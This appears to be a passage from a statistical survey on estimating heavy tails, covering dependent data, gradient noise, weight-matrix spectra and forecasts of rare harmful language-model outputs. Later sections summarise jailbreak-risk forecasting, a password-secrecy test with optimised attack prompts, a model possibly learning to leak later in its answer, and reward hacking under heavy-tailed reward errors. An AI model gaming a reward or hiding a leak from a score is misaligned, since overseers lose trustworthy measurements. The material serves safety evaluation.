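H remains consistent for many dependent sequences. Hsing showed in *On Tail Index Estimation Using Dependent Data* (1991) that both consistency and asymptotic normality extend well beyond independent data. Resnick and Stărică studied consistency for further classes of series in 1995 and 1998. Jonathan Hill, who is not the Hill the estimator is named after, weakened the conditions in *On Tail Index Estimation for Dependent, Heterogeneous Data* (2005) by restricting only the dependence between extreme values.

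The variance does change. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, write it as γ² times a dependence factor S, which for the ordinary Hill estimator means a variance of γ²·S/k, with

S = 1 + 2·(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + ...).

Here s_j measures how strongly extreme values j steps apart vary together. For independent scores every s_j is zero and S = 1.

One example is an autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus an independent heavy-tailed shock. Risk scores for successive steps of an AI agent's work could roughly follow this pattern. With q = φ^(1/γ), the extremal index is 1 − q and S is (1 + q)/(1 − q). The table uses γ = 0.5.

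| φ | Extremal index θ | Average cluster size 1/θ | Variance factor S | Independent scores that 50 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 5 |

S is larger than the average cluster size because clusters vary in size and the large ones carry more weight. Dividing k by the average cluster size would therefore make the estimate look too precise. *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence* (Drees, 2007) gives another series for which even the full distribution of cluster sizes doesn't determine the variance.

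### Estimating the variance with blocks

Drees's 2003 paper shows that the variance depends on how the counts of scores above different high levels vary together within short blocks of the series. The function *HTailIndex* (Padoan and Stupfler, 2025) estimates this variance from large blocks separated by small gaps, which make the blocks nearly independent. Its example has 2,500 values, k = 150, blocks of 65 and gaps of 15, which leaves about 31 blocks. Jonathan Hill instead estimates the variance by multiplying the deviations at every pair of times, giving less weight to pairs further apart.

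For repeated sampling, the natural block is the prompt. If the developer drew the prompts independently, no gaps are necessary. For each prompt, let D_j be the sum of (log ratio − H) over its scores in the top k. The estimated standard error of H is then

√(Σ D_j²) / k.

For identical scores this is close to the γ·√(r/k) found above, provided there are many prompts.

Dependence also complicates bias correction. According to *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, de Haan, Mercadier and Zhou showed in 2016 how to correct the bias for dependent data, though the correction increases the variance. On 15,605 daily S&P 500 returns, the ordinary estimator with k = 250 gave a tail exponent of 2.95, and the corrected one with k = 1,000 gave 3.05.

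### Keeping one score per prompt

One remedy is declustering, which keeps only the largest score in each cluster. Drees considers it most suitable for short, clearly separate clusters with a physical meaning, such as the wave heights in a single storm. Answers to the same prompt also form a clearly separate cluster, but if we keep only the largest score for each prompt, the estimate describes the worst of m answers instead of single answers.

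Keeping only the worst of the m answers to each prompt doesn't change the tail index, since the chance that this maximum exceeds x lies between P(X > x) and m·P(X > x), but it does change the probabilities. In a test with 200 prompts and ten answers to each, 50 scores above a level are 2.5% of all answers. They could come from as few as 2.5% of the prompts or as many as 25%, and an analysis of the maxima would estimate this share of prompts. To convert it to the share of single answers, the developer has to multiply by the average number of extreme answers per affected prompt and divide by m. The maximum is the right quantity if an attacker can retry each prompt m times.

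Picking one answer per prompt at random leaves the population unchanged, but the top 2.5% is then only five scores.

Declustering may also fail to make the data independent. In the S&P 500 data, the estimated θ was 0.20. Using only one weekday at a time raised it to between 0.29 and 0.50, and removing large values within twenty trading days of a larger one raised it to 0.44, still far from 1. Prompts written from the same template could cause a similar problem, in which case the cluster would be all the prompts from that template.

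Another approach is to model the dependence and analyse the residuals. Drees tested this on simulated autoregressive series of 2,000 values by estimating the one-in-1,000 level. For one of the two shock distributions, a small nonlinear change to the series made the error of the model-based estimate more than seven times that of the direct estimate. Standard tests detected the change at most 13% of the time.

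### Two kinds of cluster at once

If a developer runs every prompt with every jailbreak template, scores that share a prompt or a template may also depend on each other. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki (2024), in *Extremal Quantiles under Two-Way Clustering*, study data of this form, though their application is to economic growth. They prove that under such clustering a sample quantile far into the tail is approximately normal, even though an ordinary mean may not be. Their variance estimate adds the squared row totals of the deviations, the squared column totals, and a term for individual observations.

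In simulations with 200 rows and 200 columns, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true 1% quantile in 87% to 98% of samples. Each sample had about 400 values beyond that quantile. The theory applies to quantiles, not the Hill estimator, and requires many rows and many columns. It also requires that the square of each row's probability of an extreme value, averaged over rows, be small compared with the overall probability. The theory therefore excludes the case that should worry a developer most, in which 1% of prompts fail every time and the rest never do, because both quantities are then 1%.

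### Scores measured from a few samples

Sometimes the score is an estimate. A developer can estimate a query's elicitation probability by drawing m answers and dividing the number of harmful ones by m. The result can only be a multiple of 1/m, and for rare behaviours it is usually 0 or 1/m.

Suppose all 2,000 queries have the same elicitation probability, 0.001, and the developer draws 100 answers to each. On average, about 1,810 queries score 0, about 181 score 0.01 and about nine score 0.02 or more. If exactly nine score 0.02 and none scores higher, the Hill estimate is log 2, or 0.69, for k = 9 and about 0.12 for k = 50. These estimates reflect only counting noise, because the true probabilities are all the same. If k is large enough that the threshold is a score of 0, the formula divides by zero.

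Morozov (2023), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, analyses this kind of problem for quantities such as firms' productivity. Errors that cancel in an average don't cancel among the largest values, because a lucky error helps a value to get there. He derives how the number of samples per unit, T, must grow with the number of units, N. With normal errors of size 1/√T, it is enough that

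N^(−γ)·√(log N)/√T → 0,

where a slightly smaller number replaces γ, the shape of the true distribution, which may be negative here. For a tail without an upper limit, T can grow much more slowly than N. For a bounded tail with shape −1/2, T has to grow faster than N·log N, which is about 15,000 when N is 2,000. This is a rate, not a minimum sample size, but it suggests that 100 answers per query may be too few if the probabilities approach a ceiling.

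Morozov allows the error to depend on the true value, as counting errors do. But his condition applies to the error in the probability, whereas Hill's formula uses ratios. An error of 0.01 can double a measured probability of 0.01. Collecting new answers to the top-ranked queries would show how much of their lead was due to chance.

### Tails that change over time

Pooling scores from different weeks raises another problem, since the tail may have changed. Li and Peng estimate a tail index that varies smoothly over time. They use a moving window and apply a single threshold to all the observations in it, which helps separate changes in the tail's shape from changes in the scale of the data.

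They applied it to 9,179 daily S&P 500 losses from 1990 to 2026. An ordinary Hill estimate from the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, while their estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. A test did not reject a constant tail index (p = 0.22), but it did after they used a standard model to remove changes in volatility (p ≤ 0.02).

Each window held about 20 effective extreme losses. With that many losses and no clustering, the 90% band for the whole path extends about 64% above and below the estimate. A developer who tracks H from week to week is therefore likely to see large swings even if nothing has changed.

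### Working with a dozen clusters

The evidence for the corrections above comes from simulations, share prices, economic growth and firm productivity, not from language-model scores, so applying these corrections to prompts and answers relies on analogy. The analogy is closest for the block formula, because the developer knows which answers share a prompt. It is weaker for time-series methods, because a list of prompts has no natural order.

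Suppose the top 50 scores come from twelve prompts in roughly equal numbers. If we cautiously treat them as twelve independent scores, the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.94 times H. For H = 0.5, the tail exponent could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.3. The 95% margin for the one-in-a-million score grows from a factor of about 4 to a factor of about 18. If the prompts contribute unequally, k²/Σn_j² is a better guide to the effective number of independent scores than the number of prompts, where k is the number of top scores and n_j is the number from prompt j.

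The block formula is unreliable when there are few clusters. In the worked example with five scores over a threshold of 8, suppose the scores 40 and 22 come from the same prompt and the others from three different ones. The formula gives a standard error of 0.27, less than the 0.33 that H/√k gives for five independent scores. Resampling whole prompts doesn't solve this, because the worst prompt is missing from more than a third of the resamples. Leaving out each of the twelve prompts in turn and reporting how far H moves is more informative.

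Drawing more answers to the same twelve prompts improves the estimate for those prompts but gives little information about prompts outside the test. To estimate the tail for single answers, it is better to draw one answer to each of 2,000 prompts than ten answers to each of 200.

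## How well supported are heavy-tail claims about neural networks?

Researchers have also used tail exponents to describe neural networks themselves. The best-known claims concern the random noise in training and the weights of trained networks. In both cases the data are thousands or millions of numbers that depend on each other, much as answers to the same prompt do.

### Stable laws in gradient noise

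Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network in small steps. At each step, it uses a random minibatch of training examples to calculate a gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight. The gradient noise is the difference between this gradient and the one for the whole training set. Many theories assume that the noise is normally distributed, because a minibatch gradient is an average over examples.

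Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that each coordinate of the gradient noise follows a symmetric stable distribution with α below 2, and therefore has infinite variance. This would help explain why SGD seems to end up in wide minima of the training error, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. The time needed to leave a minimum grows exponentially with its depth if the noise is normal, but depends mainly on its width if the noise is stable, because a single jump can be enough to escape.

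They avoided the Hill estimator because it can fail for stable data, as Weron's false plateau showed. Their estimator divides the noise values X into blocks of K₁ and adds up each block to get a sum Y. Then

estimate of 1/α = ( mean of log|Y| − mean of log|X| ) / log K₁.

This works for stable data because the sum of K₁ independent symmetric stable variables has the same distribution as one of them multiplied by K₁^(1/α).

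The data came from fully connected and convolutional image classifiers. Each estimate used one list containing the noise of every weight in every minibatch. With a million weights, 50,000 training images and minibatches of 500, the list would have 100 million values and K₁ would be about 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the estimates of α were 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for the larger convolutional ones. Increasing the minibatch size had almost no effect.

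### Why other data give the same exponents

The formula measures how fast sums grow, but correlation can make sums grow quickly even without a heavy tail. Suppose the values in each block are normal with a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of a sum of 10,000 values is then about 3,160 times that of one value, compared with 100 times if the values were independent. The formula would estimate α as log 10,000 / log 3,160, or 1.14. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 1.33.

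Unequal scales have a similar effect. If the values are independent and normal, but their standard deviations follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the formula gives about 1.64. The many small values lower the mean of log|X| but hardly affect the sums.

A larger minibatch shrinks all the noise by about the same factor, which cancels from the formula. The estimates would therefore stay the same across minibatch sizes in these examples too, so this consistency is no evidence for a stable law.

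A finite training set has finitely many minibatches, so for fixed weights the minibatch noise is bounded and has finite variance. A stable law could therefore describe it at best over a limited range.

### Tests of the noise

*Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) tested directly whether gradient noise is normal. At regular points in training, the researchers drew 1,000 minibatches, projected each minibatch's gradient noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard normality tests to the projections. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the noise looked normal throughout training with minibatches of 4,096. With minibatches of 256 it looked normal at first but not later, and with minibatches of 32 it did not look normal at any point.

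They argue that even the noise at minibatch size 32 is unlikely to be stable. An average of stable variables is also stable, so if the noise at 32 were stable, the larger minibatches would have failed the tests too. They also criticise the 2019 estimate for assuming stable data and independent, identically distributed coordinates. However, each projection is a weighted sum of many coordinates and can look normal even when the individual coordinates don't. The tests are therefore better evidence against a stable law than for normal noise.

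In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain much of the disagreement by separating variation across weights from variation across minibatches. They held the 62,006 weights of a small network fixed and calculated its gradient for 5,000 minibatches of 100 images. Within a single minibatch, the gradients of the different weights passed a power-law test in 82% of cases and a normality test in 0.3%. For a single weight across minibatches, the gradients passed the normality test in 67% of cases and the power-law test in none. Only the variation across minibatches is sampling noise, but Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled it with the variation across weights.

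Passing a test is weak evidence, though. A third of the weights failed the normality test, and the power-law test didn't compare the fit with a lognormal. The results show that gradients vary widely across weights, but the exact shape of their distribution is less certain.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) tested the noise of image classifiers for heavy tails at the start, middle and end of training. The Hill plots mostly stayed above an exponent of 10, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule for choosing k gave exponents from 5 to 35. The paper also used quantile plots and the mean excess over a threshold. The mean excess fell as the threshold rose, which suggests a light tail. A false plateau like Weron's could explain an exponent between 2 and 3, but exponents of 5 or more are hard to reconcile with α near 1.1.

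*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also finds that gradient noise has finite variance, and attributes the remaining departures from normality to minibatches too small for the central limit theorem to give a good approximation.

### Heavy tails from multiplication

There is a sound theoretical reason to expect heavy tails in the weights. Near a minimum, one step of SGD for a single weight w looks roughly like

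new w = A·w + B, with A = 1 − ηh,

where η is the step size, h is the curvature of the error on that minibatch and B is a further random term. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that, under mild conditions, w has a power-law tail in the long run if multiplying by A usually shrinks it but sometimes enlarges it. The tail exponent solves

mean of |A|^α = 1.

For example, suppose ηh is 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. Then |A| is 0.5 or 1.5 and its mean is 1, so α = 1 and the weight has an infinite mean even if B is bounded. Averaging two examples per minibatch makes the larger value of |A| rarer and raises α to about 3.2. Halving the step size instead makes |A| equal to 0.75 or 0.25, so multiplying by A always shrinks the weight and the heavy tail disappears.

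As *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) recounts, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu showed in 2021 that this happens in SGD even for quadratic errors, with an exponent that depends on the step size, the minibatch size and the curvature. This result is compatible with the tests above because it describes how the weights vary over a long run, while the tests describe the noise at given weights. It also assumes a constant step size, whereas developers usually lower the step size during training and stop after a limited number of steps.

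### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Many papers on optimisation still assume heavy-tailed noise. *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (2025) describes Pareto and stable noise as widely observed, and *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites the 2019 paper as evidence that gradient norms follow a power law.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the claim to training a small language model. But it estimates the exponent with the 2019 method, so the same objections about correlated and unequal values apply. It also finds that the noise grows in proportion to the gradient, which is another source of unequal scales.

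*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) takes a less extreme position. It uses a class of distributions meant for an intermediate regime and notes that researchers have found nearly lognormal gradient magnitudes, though these are a different quantity from the noise. This position fits the evidence better, because the noise is often not normal when minibatches are small, but there is little support for infinite variance.

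### Exponents of weight matrices

The claims about trained weights come from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization. For each layer's weight matrix W, they calculate the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW and fit a density proportional to λ^(−a) to the largest ones. The exponent a is supposed to indicate how well the layer has learned.

This density exponent is one larger than the tail exponent, so a = 1 + α = 1 + 1/γ. According to *SETOL* (2025), a usually lies between 2 and 6, which corresponds to γ between 0.2 and 1. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) interprets values of a below 2 as overfitting, and *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) treats values near 2 as the practical optimum.

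Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, replaced the usual fit with a simpler measure called PL_Alpha_Hill:

PL_Alpha_Hill = 1 + 1/H(k), with k = n/2.

Here n is the number of eigenvalues, so the formula uses the largest half of them. Choosing k separately for each layer with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule made training unstable, and the fixed share gave better test accuracy.

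Zhou and colleagues' method, TempBalance, recalculates the measure during training. The layer with the smallest value gets about half the normal learning rate and the layer with the largest gets about 1.5 times, with the rate increasing linearly with the measure in between. Multiplying all the values by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to them, would not change the learning rates. Zhou and colleagues say they need a robust ranking of layers, not a precise exponent.

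*AlphaPruning* (2024) uses the same kind of measure to decide how many weights to remove from each layer, removing more from layers with larger values. *AlphaDecay* (2025) uses it to set the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for each part of the network.

### Is the ranking useful?

Using the measure has improved performance. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used it to set learning rates in language models, again with k = n/2. The table compares this method with a single learning rate for all layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over seven reasoning tests.

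| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, single rate | Perplexity, layer-wise | Accuracy, single rate | Accuracy, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 47.1% | 49.0% |
| 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 51.2% | 51.9% |

The gain was smaller with longer training. For a model with 135 million parameters, the method lowered perplexity from 17.86 to 17.03. Assigning the learning rates at random gave 17.97, and reversing the ranking gave 27.18, so the ranking contains useful information.

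That information may come partly from the shape of the matrices. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the eigenvalues of a random matrix are more concentrated when it is far from square. A long, narrow layer can therefore look badly trained just because of its shape.

The size of this bias follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with independent random entries. The values below are for untrained matrices.

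| Matrix | PL_Alpha_Hill before training |
|---|---|
| Square | 2.1 |
| 768 × 2,048 | 3.0 |
| 512 × 100 | 3.8 |

In the smaller models of He and colleagues, the hidden width is 768 and the feed-forward layers expand it to 2,048. If the attention matrices are square, the method would give the feed-forward layers higher learning rates before any training. Ranking layers by type alone might capture part of the gain, and comparisons with random or reversed rates don't test this. The comparison did include one fixed schedule based on another property of the layers, which did worse, with a perplexity of 18.54.

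Hu and colleagues correct the bias by cutting each matrix into overlapping pieces of the same shape and pooling their eigenvalues. On the language model LLaMA-7B with 80% of its weights removed, the correction lowered AlphaPruning's perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. With 70% removed, perplexity fell from 18.7 to 18.5, which is within the variation between runs. The gain at 80% depended on the size and number of pieces, with perplexities ranging from 79 to 99. For four image classifiers, the correction raised TempBalance's average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

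### Does it show a power law?

The estimate for the untrained square matrix is 2.1, close to the supposed optimum of 2, even though its eigenvalues follow a bounded distribution without a power-law tail. The theorems about the Hill estimator also don't apply, because they require k/n to shrink toward zero as n grows, and using half of the eigenvalues keeps it at one half.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, looked for a power law in the large eigenvalues of several image classifiers. In three of the four networks they examined most closely, a Hill-type plot had no flat section. In the fourth, VGG19, the exponent was about 1 over a middle range and about 2 for the largest eigenvalues. The test from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* rejected a power law in six of eight cases. They conclude that a fitted exponent is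 a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a property of the tail.

The usual standard error doesn't apply to these exponents either. With 384 of 768 eigenvalues, γ/√k gives an error of 5%, but eigenvalues of a matrix repel each other and are spaced more evenly than independent values. In an interval expected to contain 100 values, the count has a standard deviation of about 10 if the values are independent and about 1.2 if they are eigenvalues of a random matrix. Thamm and colleagues found similarly regular spacing after training. The formula therefore probably overstates the random scatter, but it leaves out the much larger error from fitting a power law to a distribution with a different shape. Training the same network several times would give a more relevant measure of uncertainty.

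Eigenvalues are also bounded, because they add up to the sum of the squared weights. A matrix has a fixed number of them, so there is no larger population to extrapolate to.

Existing theorems give limited support to heavy-tail claims about neural networks. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* cites proofs that matrices with heavy-tailed random entries have heavy-tailed spectra. But according to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, a layer's entries should not be strongly heavy-tailed, and the heavy tail in its eigenvalues is a sign of strong correlations.

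### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network science had a similar dispute. A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law, and for years researchers reported such networks in biology, technology and society. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman examined 24 data sets of many kinds and found the power law truly convincing in only one, the frequencies of words in English text.

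Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset applied similar tests to nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019). Only about 4% met their strictest criteria, and for most networks a lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law.

Ivan Voitalov and co-authors replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that these tests check for an exact power law above a threshold, which real data hardly ever follow. They instead define a scale-free network by regular variation, and use the Hill estimator with two others that can give zero or negative shape estimates. Scale-free networks are not rare by this standard.

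Both conclusions can be right because they concern different claims. Data can refute an exact power law, but no finite sample can refute regular variation, which is the more realistic assumption. For SGD, Kesten's theorem predicts a power law only in the limit, so rejecting an exact power law would not disprove that prediction. The eigenvalues of a single finite matrix have no such limit, so the only question is how well a power law fits them over the observed range.

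### What a credible claim must report

The problems in these studies suggest a short list:

- What one observation is, which observations the authors pooled, and how many independent units they come from. In gradient noise, pooling weights with minibatches changed the conclusion.
- Whether the exponent is γ, α or the density exponent a.
- The estimator, the value of k, how the authors chose it, and the estimates for other values of k.
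- The result of the same procedure on artificial data without a heavy tail but with the same structure. This could be normal noise with the measured correlations and scales, or an untrained matrix of the same shape.
- A comparison with a lognormal and, if the values have a maximum, with a power law that has a cutoff.
- An error estimate that allows for dependence, for example from repeated training runs.

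If a paper uses the exponent only to rank layers, the power law doesn't have to be true. The paper should then show that the ranking improves results on new data and does better than a simple rule based on layer type or shape.

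## What have studies of language-model scores found?

The best-known forecast of rare language-model failures doesn't use the Hill estimator, but it assumes the same kind of power law. Jones and colleagues wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability p among n deployment queries from a test with only m queries. They convert each p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that the log survival probability follows a straight line for high scores:

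log P(ψ > s) = a·s + b, with a below zero.

The variable Z = 1/(−log p) equals e^ψ. The straight line means that P(Z > z) = e^b·z^a, so Z has a Pareto tail with exponent −a and γ = −1/a. Unlike p, Z can follow a power law, because it goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Every forecast of Z converts back to a valid probability. Hill's formula applied to Z gives the mean excess of ψ, which is the average of ψ(i) − ψ(k+1) over the top k scores.

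Jones and colleagues use the ten highest scores, and the Hill estimate for k = 10 has a relative standard error of 32%. Suppose γ = 0.2 and the eleventh-highest p in a test of 1,000 queries is one in a million. The power law then gives p = 3.1% for the one-in-100,000 query. The forecast falls to 0.5% if γ is one standard error lower and rises to 11% if γ is one standard error higher.

Jones and colleagues argue for the straight line partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. They suggest that searching through more queries could work similarly. They also note that the maxima of many distributions lead to the same limit.

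### Least squares or Hill?

Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares, with the log survival probability as the outcome, instead of averaging the excesses. The fit needs an estimated survival probability for each score. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from one of the original graphs that the estimate is i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score.

These positions make the fitted γ too large on average. The highest of m scores gets a survival probability of 1/(m + 1), but the logarithm of its true survival probability is on average about 0.58 lower than the logarithm of 1/(m + 1). The top points therefore look less extreme than they are, and the line predicts scores that rise too quickly.

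The error is easiest to calculate for a regression with ψ as the outcome, because the fitted γ is then a weighted sum of the spacings. With ten points and an exactly exponential tail, the fitted γ is on average 21% above the true γ, and its standard deviation is 49% of the true γ. The Hill estimate is unbiased in this case and has a standard deviation of 32% of the true γ. The regression that Jones and colleagues use gives the first regression's estimate divided by the squared correlation, so its estimate is never smaller than the first.

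Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points, the noise raises the forecast of the highest deployment score on average, whatever the size of the deployment. Other plotting positions can remove this bias but not the variance.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer to each query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, with m from 100 to 1,000 and n from 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all m values of ψ, which makes −log p lognormal.

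The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten. "Behaviour frequency" is the share of queries with p above a chosen level. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once.

| Forecast | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
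| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions, m = 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, power-seeking and similar choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the worst query, the straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the lognormal in 72%. An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so even the better method is often far off. The line came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average.

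When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. A fitted γ that is too large would produce this pattern.

The study varies m and n but always fits ten points, so it doesn't show how to choose k. As m rises from 100 to 1,000, the average error for the worst query falls from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten. The ten points are the top 10% of the scores when m is 100 and the top 1% when m is 1,000, so the improvement suggests that bias matters. Averaging the forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets cut the error from 0.80 to 0.38, so noise matters too. A developer with a single test set can reduce the noise only by fitting more points, which brings back some of the bias.

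In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained useful instructions, to estimate the probability p of such an answer. The average error in predicting p for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test. The errors are small partly because p was already fairly high and can't exceed 1, and partly because the largest deployment had only 10,000 queries.

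### A forecast that was too low for every model

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

This is the opposite of the bias from noise, and they give two possible reasons. If ψ has a heavier tail than an exponential, its quantiles bend upwards and rise above the fitted line. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. In one of their experiments, a model must keep a password secret, and about three of every 935 prompts are attacks optimised by computer. A random test set of 44 prompts misses all three about 87% of the time, and no fit to ordinary prompts can predict the scores of the missing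 ones.

The training experiments on the toxic prompts used the top 50 of 250 scores for the fit, because with fewer points the error is large even if the tail is perfectly straight. For an exponential tail, raising k from 10 to 50 lowers the Hill estimate's relative standard error from 32% to 14%. But the top 50 scores make up 20% of the sample, and a straight line is harder to justify for that large a share.

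The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a line through the scores in a small random subset predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

Training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model might learn to leak the password later in its answer, beyond the part the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model leaked it in none.

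### Toxicity scores and three false alarms

Zhou asked whether the shape of the tail distinguishes models with the same average toxicity, both across all outputs and across the worst tenth. The study covers four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed up to 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier gave each completion a toxicity probability. Zhou fitted generalized Pareto distributions instead of using the Hill estimator, and set the sample size, acceptance thresholds and other rules before the main runs.

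The pilot added noise to one model's (Qwen2.5-3B) internal representation of the prompts. With 100 scores above the threshold, the estimated shape rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. With 30,000 prompts, and so about 1,500 scores above the threshold, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot's difference of 0.28 was weak evidence of an effect, because the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.26 when each uses 100 scores. All the pilot fits had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so passing such a test is little evidence that the shape estimate is precise.

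According to Zhou's sample-size formula, detecting a shape difference of 0.1 between two models with 80% power takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model if both shapes are near zero. With 30 scores from each, the smallest detectable difference is 0.72. If the shapes are near 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 5,700 scores from each model, so even the full study could detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on the probability scale.

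The choice of scale caused another false alarm. On the probability scale, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the shape estimates for the four models were 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. After Zhou converted the scores to logits and raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, the estimates were −0.18 to 0.00 and all four fits passed.

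Changing the threshold and the scale together makes it hard to separate their effects. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold alone moved the shape on the probability scale from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its worst scores are just below 1. The higher threshold also leaves only 300 scores, which makes the goodness-of-fit test easier to pass. It is still reasonable to conclude that the logits have light tails, because normally distributed logits would give a shape of about −0.1 at that threshold, in the middle of the observed range.

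The last false alarm came from trying several thresholds. On the logit scale, the shape estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 at the 97th percentile, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair of models passed the same checks at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile. Zhou rejected the result because it failed a rule that the shape must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

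This rule is very strict. Even if the tail were exactly generalized Pareto with a shape parameter near zero, the estimates at the 97th and 99th percentiles would differ by more than 0.05 in about 29% of samples of this size. The rule therefore prevents false alarms but also rejects many real differences.

Only one pair of models had similar enough averages for the planned comparison at the 99th percentile. The two models' tail shapes differed by 0.095, just below the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set. The study therefore found no evidence that tail shape adds information, but it couldn't have ruled out a modest effect.

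Zhou also scored the same completions by their average negative log-likelihood under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models in the study. This score has no upper limit, but the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold tried. The highest-scoring outputs included stray code, website boilerplate and broken endings, and the scores of such different kinds of text may not share a single tail.

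### Hill plots of a reward model

In an older study, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did use the Hill estimator. They studied the tails of reward models because developers train language models to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They prove that if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and no real improvement.

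"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports Hill plots for scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. For 30,000 random token sequences, the estimate was near 0.20 at larger k (the number of extreme values used) and fluctuated at smaller k. For 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, the plot never levelled off. The paper does not choose a single k, and concludes from the Hill plots and several quantile plots that the rewards are probably light-tailed.

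The Hill plots add little to that conclusion. If 0.20 is an estimate of γ, it corresponds to a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy-tailed by the paper's definition. But a normal distribution centred at zero gives a similar value, about 0.17 for its top 2.5%. The estimate also depends on where the reward scale places zero, which is arbitrary. The quantile plots are better evidence, especially for the Llama sequences, whose rewards looked approximately normal.

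Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary Llama outputs. But it was so improbable that producing it even 1% of the time would incur a large penalty and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found outputs that random sampling would never have found, though a stronger search might find higher rewards.

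### Sampling the rare answers directly

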